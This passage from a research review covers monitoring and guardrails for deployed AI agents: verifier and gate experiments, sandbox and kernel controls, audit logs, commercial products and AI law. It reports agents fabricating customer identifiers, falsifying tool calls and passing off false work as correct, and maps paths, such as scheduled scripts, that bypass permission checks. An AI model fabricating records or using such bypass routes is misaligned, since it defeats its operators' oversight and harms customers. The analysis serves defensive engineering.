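Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, and it didn't fall in any of the four settings when the researchers added one. Overall completion hardly changed either, so the experiment doesn't show that blocking prevented safe work. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" mainly to mean the extra computation. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, although some of those tokens went to the planner.

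The 94% figure comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. The paper describes it as a share of non-compliant actions in one place and as a share of episodes in another.

Most of the violations involved identifiers the agent had made up. In one case, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the plain agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted this. The verifier would not have stopped this search, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer. A symbolic check could reject any name or number that hadn't appeared earlier in the trace, and Sah and colleagues propose something similar.

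The safe completion figures may also be unreliable. The paper presents one GPT-OSS-20B airline run as an example of a safe recovery after a block, but its table reports no safe completions for that setting. In that run, the customer typed in their own user ID. The paper's definition of a violation includes identifiers that don't come from retrieved data, so the audit may have counted customer-supplied IDs as violations.

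Rejections alone seem to have reduced completion only slightly. Agents with a verifier completed 18.7% of the runs that had a rejection but no tool error, compared with 21.3% of the runs with neither. Completion was lower in runs with only a tool error (13.1%) and lowest in runs with both (7.7%). Harder tasks may lead to more rejections and errors, so blocking might not have caused these differences.

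### Completion with symbolic guardrails

Hong and colleagues found that task completion stayed level or rose when they added symbolic guardrails to agents on the three benchmarks whose rules they had analysed. In the runs without guardrails, the software recorded violations but didn't block them.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Completed, no guardrails | Completed, with guardrails |
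|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The gains on τ²-Bench could be due to chance, but the other two were statistically significant. However, the agent completed 64% of the medical tasks with the benchmark's original, more general tools, and the guardrails' advantage over that figure was not significant.

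With guardrails, no run broke an enforced rule, because the software rejected every call that would have broken one. From reading the runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that a block can also help the agent finish. The block stops the agent from ending with the wrong result, and the error message explains which rule the call would have broken, so the agent can try something else. They didn't test guardrails without this explanation, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

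The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Sah and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Airline and retail | Airline, in-car assistance and medical records |
| Agent's model | GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B | GPT-4o or GPT-5 |
| Check | A language model acting as judge | Code that tests the call or asks the user |
| After a block | The reason and up to three attempts, after which the last proposal goes through | An error message with the reason and the broken rule |
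| Violations counted | Skipped identity checks, missing permission and made-up identifiers | Only violations of rules that the guardrails can enforce |

The two studies conflict much less than their best-known results suggest, since neither found a large loss of completed work. They disagree mainly about safe completion, and the models and the choice of rules explain much of that difference. Sah and colleagues used weaker agents and counted violations that the verifier was told to allow. Hong and colleagues didn't count violations that their guardrails couldn't detect, so a run could count as safe even if the agent made a false promise in its reply. Feedback probably doesn't explain the difference, because agents in both experiments received a reason for each block.

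### Does an explanation help after a block?

Sankar and colleagues tested how a gate's feedback affects task completion, using LeanGuard, their formally verified gate. They ran five Qwen models on τ²-Bench, with 1,390 runs in each condition. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate. When the gate returned only a notice that a call had not run, completion fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant loss. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, completion was 70.9%, not significantly different from the result without a gate.

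The 3.8-point loss amounts to about 53 tasks. At least 28 of the runs without a gate contained a forbidden call that changed data, so unexplained blocks reduced the number of completed tasks by up to two for each such run they prevented. That might be worthwhile for large payments but not for address changes.

Feedback also reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. With feedback, agents later carried out 9.1% of the blocked actions properly, for instance after looking up the customer, compared with 5.5% without it. Many of the blocked actions should never have gone ahead, so even a perfect agent wouldn't reach 100%. The difference in completion with and without feedback was not statistically significant, and the largest model did worse with feedback than with bare denials. The evidence that explanations reduce pointless retries is stronger than the evidence that they help agents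 finish tasks.

### Checks that block too much

Symbolic checks can still stop agents from finishing many tasks if they lack the information to recognise a permitted action. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared two guardrails on 50 airline tasks. ToolGuard, an earlier system, turns the policy into code that checks a call without seeing the conversation. PolicyGuard uses a judge that reads the conversation and tells the agent what is missing. The scores are the share of tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts.

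| Agent's model | No guardrail | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard's poor result with Claude came from the 26 tasks that required changing a booking. Claude completed 13 of these reliably without a guardrail, 5 with ToolGuard and 15 with PolicyGuard. ToolGuard blocked 79% of the changes Claude attempted, compared with 37% for PolicyGuard.

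About two-thirds of the airline's requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. For example, a booking call looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed to it. When Kang and colleagues tested a version of their judge without access to the conversation, the agent completed none of the tasks that required a change.

Hong and colleagues' symbolic checks didn't have this problem on airline tasks, probably because their software asked the customer for confirmation itself, so the checks didn't have to find it in the chat. They also wrote their checks by hand. The retailer could ask for confirmation in the same way, with a "Confirm this refund?" button. PolicyGuard avoids this extra step but relies on a judge that can err, and several of its gains for individual models could be due to chance.

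Restricting permissions can reduce task completion far more than any single check does. In a separate test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. Successful attacks through direct instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

Data that changes while the agent is working can also cause false blocks. Suppose the agent reads the kettle order, and a colleague adds a delivery note before the refund goes through. A version check blocks the refund because the record has changed. A more precise check tests only whether the order is still eligible and unrefunded, so it allows the refund.

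*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared such checks on a real database with scripted changes. Of 1,600 harmless cases, the version check blocked 80%, a check for any change in the whole system blocked all of them, and the precise check blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe action that the written conditions covered, but the precise check missed all five additional hazards that its conditions didn't cover. The retailer would therefore have to think carefully about what can make a refund invalid.

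An operator can look for false blocks before deployment by replaying cases that were handled correctly. *TACT-Bench* (2026) did this with its own symbolic guardrail. The correct solutions contained 116 tool calls, of which 27 reached a check, and the guardrail blocked none of them. This is a useful minimum test, but it may miss false blocks that occur when an agent reaches the same result by a different permitted route.

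### How much delay does a check add?

Symbolic checks are fast. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the median time was 0.10 milliseconds for the version check and 0.19 milliseconds for the precise one. A database transaction that read the record, checked it and retried after a conflict took 0.68 milliseconds. Even the 1 to 3 milliseconds that AgentSpec takes would be unnoticeable in a customer conversation.

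Extra model calls take much longer. On airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B made about 12 calls per task as a plain agent and 25 with Sah and colleagues' planner and verifier. The delay also depends on what the agent does after a block. On tasks that required a change, ToolGuard added 3.9 to 5.8 turns and PolicyGuard added 1.7 to 3.8. ToolGuard's checks are ordinary code, but its fixed error messages led agents to retry blindly, so a customer could wait longer than with a slower check that explains what to do.

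Few studies report comparable figures for the time that monitors add. Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found a time per check in milliseconds only for AgentSpec. They also found no study that reported the effect on total task time, although Kamath and colleagues do give task times for Agent-C.

### How certain is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues' August 2026 review covers 38 studies from searches of six databases. They graded the evidence with GRADE, a system from medicine that rates certainty as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. In their version, each claim starts at High and loses a level for each of these problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, tests that differ from real use, and too little data. A rating of Very Low means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

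Seven of the nine main claims received the lowest rating, including the perfect compliance reported for AgentSpec and Agent-C in limited domains, the early warnings from ProbGuard, and the verifier tax. The other two were rated Moderate, but neither is about whether monitors work. One is that no agent scored above 60% on a large 2024 safety benchmark, though current models may well do better. The other is that language models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time.

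The review marked the verifier tax claim down three levels because it rests on one study with one benchmark and limited reporting of uncertainty. The review words the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe completion rate). Sah and colleagues' results don't show that reduction, so the claim has a bigger problem than a lack of replication.

The grading is more lenient than GRADE's guidelines, which start observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues suggest that readers who prefer this standard lower every rating by one level. However, the search ended in May 2026, before the replay study and the experiments with PolicyGuard and LeanGuard appeared. These add newer models and more direct comparisons, but the two live experiments both used simulated customers from τ²-Bench. If the simulated customers are more patient than real ones, for example, both experiments could underestimate how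 many people give up after a block.

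## How are deployed agents monitored in practice?

Most of the experiments described so far tested a single monitor on simulated tasks. Operators of deployed agents usually combine several kinds of control, so that one can catch what another misses. The retailer might use five layers of control, which cover the four categories of rule (behaviour, resource use, safety and coordination) to different degrees.

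| Layer | Example at the retailer | Categories it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and sandboxes | The agent has no tool for changing prices, and its scripts can't reach the internet | Safety; resource use, if the sandbox also limits computing time |
| Checks before a call | A gate blocks a refund above the order total | Behaviour, safety and spending |
| Logs and alerts | An employee gets an alert when a handover has gone unanswered for ten minutes | All four, if every agent writes to the same log |
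| Human approval | A manager approves refunds above 100 euros | Safety and spending |
| Review afterwards | An employee reads a sample of emails and looks for false promises | All four, but only after the event |

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. In *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, Ableidinger (2026) explains that an agent needs one because, when it runs on someone's laptop, it typically inherits everything that person can access, often including credentials held in memory. A sandbox enforces its limits whatever the model outputs, but it can't distinguish a proper refund from a wrong one, because both use the same permitted tool.

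*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) also lists corrective controls, which act after an alert, for instance by ending the session or undoing a change. The retailer could use these controls to restore an order record, but not to recall an email.

Coordination between agents gets the least protection. Permissions and approvals normally apply to a single agent's calls, so a task that is handed over but never picked up doesn't trigger either one. Resource use is often limited by the default settings in agent frameworks, which mostly cap the number of steps rather than the money spent.

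Alerts also need somebody to act on them, as OpenAI's experience before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates.

### What current products check

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* described the controls in Foundry, the company's platform for building and running agents. Developers choose the guardrails, and a policy engine called "agent controls" applies them while the agent runs. The engine combines fixed rules, classifiers and judgments by a language model, and works with other frameworks and clouds.

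A new compliance dashboard is meant for administrators responsible for hundreds of agents. Its policies can restrict which models, types of agent, tools and network destinations a team may use, and can require guardrails such as protection against jailbreaks. These policies mostly cover how an agent is set up, so an administrator could use them to find an agent that uses an unapproved model, but not a retailer's agent that issues refunds before looking up the customer. The retailer would have to write a separate control for that rule.

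Cisco's Project Quarry is closer to the research on the order of actions. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for detecting attacks that only emerge across a sequence of individually harmless actions. According to *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, from the French trade site Goodtech, Quarry checks a session's full history, including messages, tool calls and their results. It compiles each rule into a finite-state machine at load time, so a faulty rule stops the program before it reads any session. A rule can also call a classifier, for instance to find instructions hidden in an image.

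In one example, an agent is allowed to read a credentials file and to send requests to an outside server, but Quarry raises an alert if the agent sends a request within four steps of reading the file. The retailer could write a similar rule for an agent that opens one customer's record and then emails someone else. The short window limits false alarms, but the rule would miss an agent that took a few more harmless steps in between. A rule based on the data's provenance wouldn't have this gap, but it needs software that tracks the data.

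Superagent's *Rule language* describes another product whose rules can cover sequences of calls. Each rule can be set to "monitor", "enforce" or "disabled", so the retailer could run a new rule in monitoring mode for a few weeks and count the false alarms before letting it block a refund. Quarry and Superagent suggest that shipped defences are starting to check more than one call at a time, although they don't show how many operators write such rules.

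Other products work at different points around the agent:

- **Suspicious programs.** Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a watcher process that collects events from running agents and analyses their scripts for malicious code. The watcher can take up to a minute to start, so a short refund case might be over before it collects anything.
- **Tool traffic.** Cisco's data sheet for AI Defense, a commercial product, says that it inspects agents' actions and tool calls in traffic that uses the Model Context Protocol.
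- **The environment.** Cisco's *Enterprise Autonomous Agents* describes OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents. It gives each agent its own sandbox and adds a policy engine and a "privacy router".

Some vendors also want their controls to work together. *Securing the Agentic Future* (Sheth and Sambamoorthy) presents Agent Control as an open standard for governing agents at run time, with Cisco as a launch partner.

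These descriptions come mainly from the companies that sell or publish the products. They cover what each product can do, but a retailer would still need to test how many violations it catches and how much legitimate work it blocks.

### Which actions pass through a check?

A control can check only the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can have an effect, such as calling a remote tool, starting a program or opening a network connection. They worked out which of these paths a control can check from different positions.

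| Position of the control | Paths it always checks | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway for remote tool calls | 1 of 15 | The full request |
| A gateway that also carries local tool calls | 3 of 15 | The full request |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 of 15 | The tool's name, its arguments and the session |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 of 15 | Files, network addresses and processes, but not the tool or session |

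The kernel is the core of an operating system, through which programs access files and networks. A control there covers the most paths but receives the least meaningful information. If a script contacted the payment provider, the control could record the connection, but not that the script was refunding 80 euros for a kettle. It would also receive events from programs unrelated to the agent.

Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel. In one, the agent hands a job to the system's scheduler. For example, a permitted tool might schedule a script for midnight, which would then run without passing through the agent's permission system or the gateway, so adding a second gateway wouldn't help.

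The researchers tested part of this analysis by running the same 15 scripted actions in each arrangement, without a language model that could vary them. Before each run, the test software sent an action that the control had to refuse, and continued only if the control refused it. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, so the results didn't depend on the control's own log.

Together, the agent's permission system and a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. The researchers ran the two arrangements separately, but combining the arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. ActPlane covered far fewer than the 13 paths in the table because it monitors only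 some kinds of kernel event.

The 15 actions in the test used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on reasoning rather than test results. "Checked" means only that an action passed through a control, not that the control made the right decision.

The paper's classification of Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files is also questionable. It gives them as examples of direct operations that a permission system misses, but Anthropic's hooks can run before any tool call and can therefore hold a file edit. The finding applies better to operations that code carries out inside a tool after the tool has received permission to run.

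A low count also isn't always a problem. If the retailer's agent can do nothing except call four tools through one gateway, checking that path is enough. The other paths matter when the agent can run scripts or use a browser, so the sandbox and the gate depend on each other.

### What open-source projects contain

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, searched the code, documentation and configuration files of 157 open-source agent projects for controls and tests. They reviewed the projects as they stood in May 2026, and each had at least 100 stars on GitHub.

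| Found in the repository | Projects |
|---|---|
| A way for the agent to run commands on its host computer | 148 of 157 (94%) |
| Approval or authorisation, among those 148 | 137 (93%) |
| Sandboxing, among those 148 | 103 (70%) |
| Permission rules, among those 148 | 98 (66%) |
| Ordinary software tests | 137 of 157 (87%) |
| Tests of security or safety | 95 of 157 (61%) |
| Tests with prompt injection or other adversarial input | 8 of 157 (5%) |

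The category behind the 93% is broad enough to include an API login, so the figure doesn't mean that a person approves commands in nearly every project. The figures also count any control found in a project, even if it doesn't cover every route to the same action.

Uneven coverage seems to be common. In 123 projects (78%), the reviewers found a possible way for an action that is checked in one mode to run without that check in another, such as an automatic mode. They treated these routes as places to investigate, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. The retailer would have this problem if its chat system required a manager's approval for large refunds but its nightly returns program called the refund tool directly.

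Dai and colleagues therefore recommend defining a control by what it protects rather than by the interface a request comes through. The refund rule should apply to every refund, whether the request comes from a chat, a scheduled program or another agent. For each high-risk route, they also recommend a test that fails if somebody removes the control.

The shortage of adversarial tests is the clearest gap between practice and research. Researchers have had public benchmarks for prompt injection since 2024, yet very few projects include such tests in their own code. The study's reviewers found that untrusted material, such as a web page, could influence a later action in 45 projects, and 44 of them (97.8%) had no adversarial test.

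The sample is mostly coding agents and personal assistants, with only 14 projects for a specific field. The reviewers manually checked what automated searches and language models had found, but didn't calculate how often two reviewers agreed. The study is good evidence that adversarial tests are rare in public code, but weaker evidence about customer-service agents.

### Records that nobody checks

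Most agents keep records that a monitor could use. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems, including Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. Eleven are products or tools, and the twelfth, OSWorld, is a benchmark.

| What the documentation clearly describes | Systems, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Keeping the output of tools | 11 |
| Keeping a record of changes to files | 9 |
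| Keeping a structured log | 7 |
| Running tests | 5 |
| Keeping screenshots | 4 |
| Checking evidence before accepting the work as complete | 2 |

The last kind of check rejects an agent's claim to have finished until the trace contains specified evidence, such as a successful run of the developer's tests for a coding agent. Two systems have such a check, OSWorld and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, and only Copilot is a product. Copilot's check, though, depends largely on the tests that developers have set up. Four other products have a partial version.

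The retailer could do the same with refund confirmations by keeping a case open until the trace contained a successful refund for the amount stated in the email.

Ng and colleagues also collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a model or agent presented false or harmful work as correct. In one, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline was held responsible. The researchers identified the evidence that would have exposed each error: a source lookup in eight cases, a log in eight, a test run in seven, a person's approval in five, and a screenshot or a check of some outside system in the other four.

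The collection shows that simple checks could have exposed many well-known errors. It contains only failures that became public, so it doesn't show how often agents make such errors. The paper's estimates of what would have worked may be optimistic, because they rely on hindsight and the paper argues for building safety controls around the model.

### Log formats and altered records

An operator that uses software from several suppliers needs logs that its monitor can read. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, can link the steps of a workflow to the model and tool calls within them. In the kettle case, the operator could then use a log to trace the refund to the billing agent's task, and that task to the customer-service agent's handover.

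Logs with the same structure may still differ in meaning, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies. One system might write "refund successful" when the payment provider accepts the request, and another only when the money arrives. A monitor that treated the two entries as equivalent could send a confirmation before the money arrives.

The survey also finds that detailed logs may not contain enough evidence. A log may record the inputs and results of a refund call but omit who authorised it, so the survey lists permission information separately. Approval was also among the fields missing from the recorded benchmark runs.

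Someone may also alter a log after the event. Ng and colleagues propose a hash chain to make such changes visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and even a small change to the data almost always produces a different code. The hash of each event also depends on the previous one:

*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(event *i*, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

If an employee changed the refund in event 5 from 800 to 80 euros, the hash of that event and all later hashes would no longer match. The employee could recalculate them all, so the retailer should regularly store the latest hash somewhere the employee can't change it. A hash chain can't correct an entry that was false from the start, such as the falsified tool calls that METR found in some transcripts from the July 2026 incident.

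### What happens when the agent gets it wrong?

A log can show what an agent did without giving anyone a way to stop or correct it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined this problem in 46 research papers and 17 other public documents, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. They argue that a person who stops watching each step relies more on the surrounding software to check the agent.

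For each source, they recorded whether it clearly described several functions.

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before an important action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

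The large middle group includes many sources that mentioned human review but didn't explain when it happened or what the reviewer could see. Retrying a failed call didn't count as recovery, because it doesn't repair harm that has already occurred.

The way the researchers chose their sources partly explains the difference between the first two rows and the rest. They included a source only if it described some way in which software connects the agent to the outside world, so descriptions of tools were bound to be common. Many of the papers were also about measuring what agents can do, so complaints were largely outside their scope. The counts, which are based on one person's coding, therefore describe public writing about agents and are weak evidence of how many deployed systems have these functions.

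The last four functions are still a useful list for an operator. If the retailer asks customers for confirmation, it should do so just before the refund and show the order, the amount and the card. An independent check should use the order record instead of the agent's summary. If the money goes to the wrong card, the retailer may have to compensate the customer because it can't reverse the payment. If the agent refuses a refund, the customer needs a case number and a person who can reconsider the decision.

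Research on monitors covers only part of how deployed agents are monitored in practice. For example, a gate that correctly enforces a retailer's refund policy doesn't give a customer who was refused a refund for a broken kettle any way to show that the agent read the wrong order. The retailer could also specify how refusals are disputed, with a rule such as "Every disputed refusal reaches an employee within one working day."

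### What public evidence can't show

Public code and documentation can understate or overstate the controls a company uses. The company may have approval systems, network restrictions and review teams that don't appear in any repository, or it may have switched off a control that its supplier's documentation describes. Dai and colleagues note that their review may not include hosted services, controls run by model providers or the settings of a particular deployment.

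In a 2026 Deloitte report cited in the log survey by Wang and colleagues, 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The companies assessed themselves and may mean quite different things by "mature".

Error rates from live systems are even harder to find. A rare exception is Anthropic's measurement of false blocks on 10,000 real calls in Claude Code, a coding agent. A retailer with a customer-service agent can't learn from the public studies how often a typical competitor's gate blocks a proper refund, or how many wrong refunds go unnoticed.

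### What the law requires

The main AI laws require some companies to keep records or report incidents, but leave operators to decide most of the specific rules that a monitor checks.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed duty to keep logs. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers of these systems and organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

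An agent that only handles refunds probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act. If the retailer also let the agent decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it probably would be. The logging duty would then apply, but a log that met this duty might not contain everything needed to check the retailer's own rules.

California and New York have laws on incident reporting for companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer can report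 such deception only if some other part of its monitoring detects it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law would require the retailer to report an ordinary wrong refund.

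Organisations that follow NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework plan how they will monitor AI systems after deployment, including how people can appeal or override a decision and how the organisation will respond to incidents and recover from them. A retailer that followed it would have to specify the two functions that Shi and DiFranzo found least often: recovery and a way to challenge the agent's actions.
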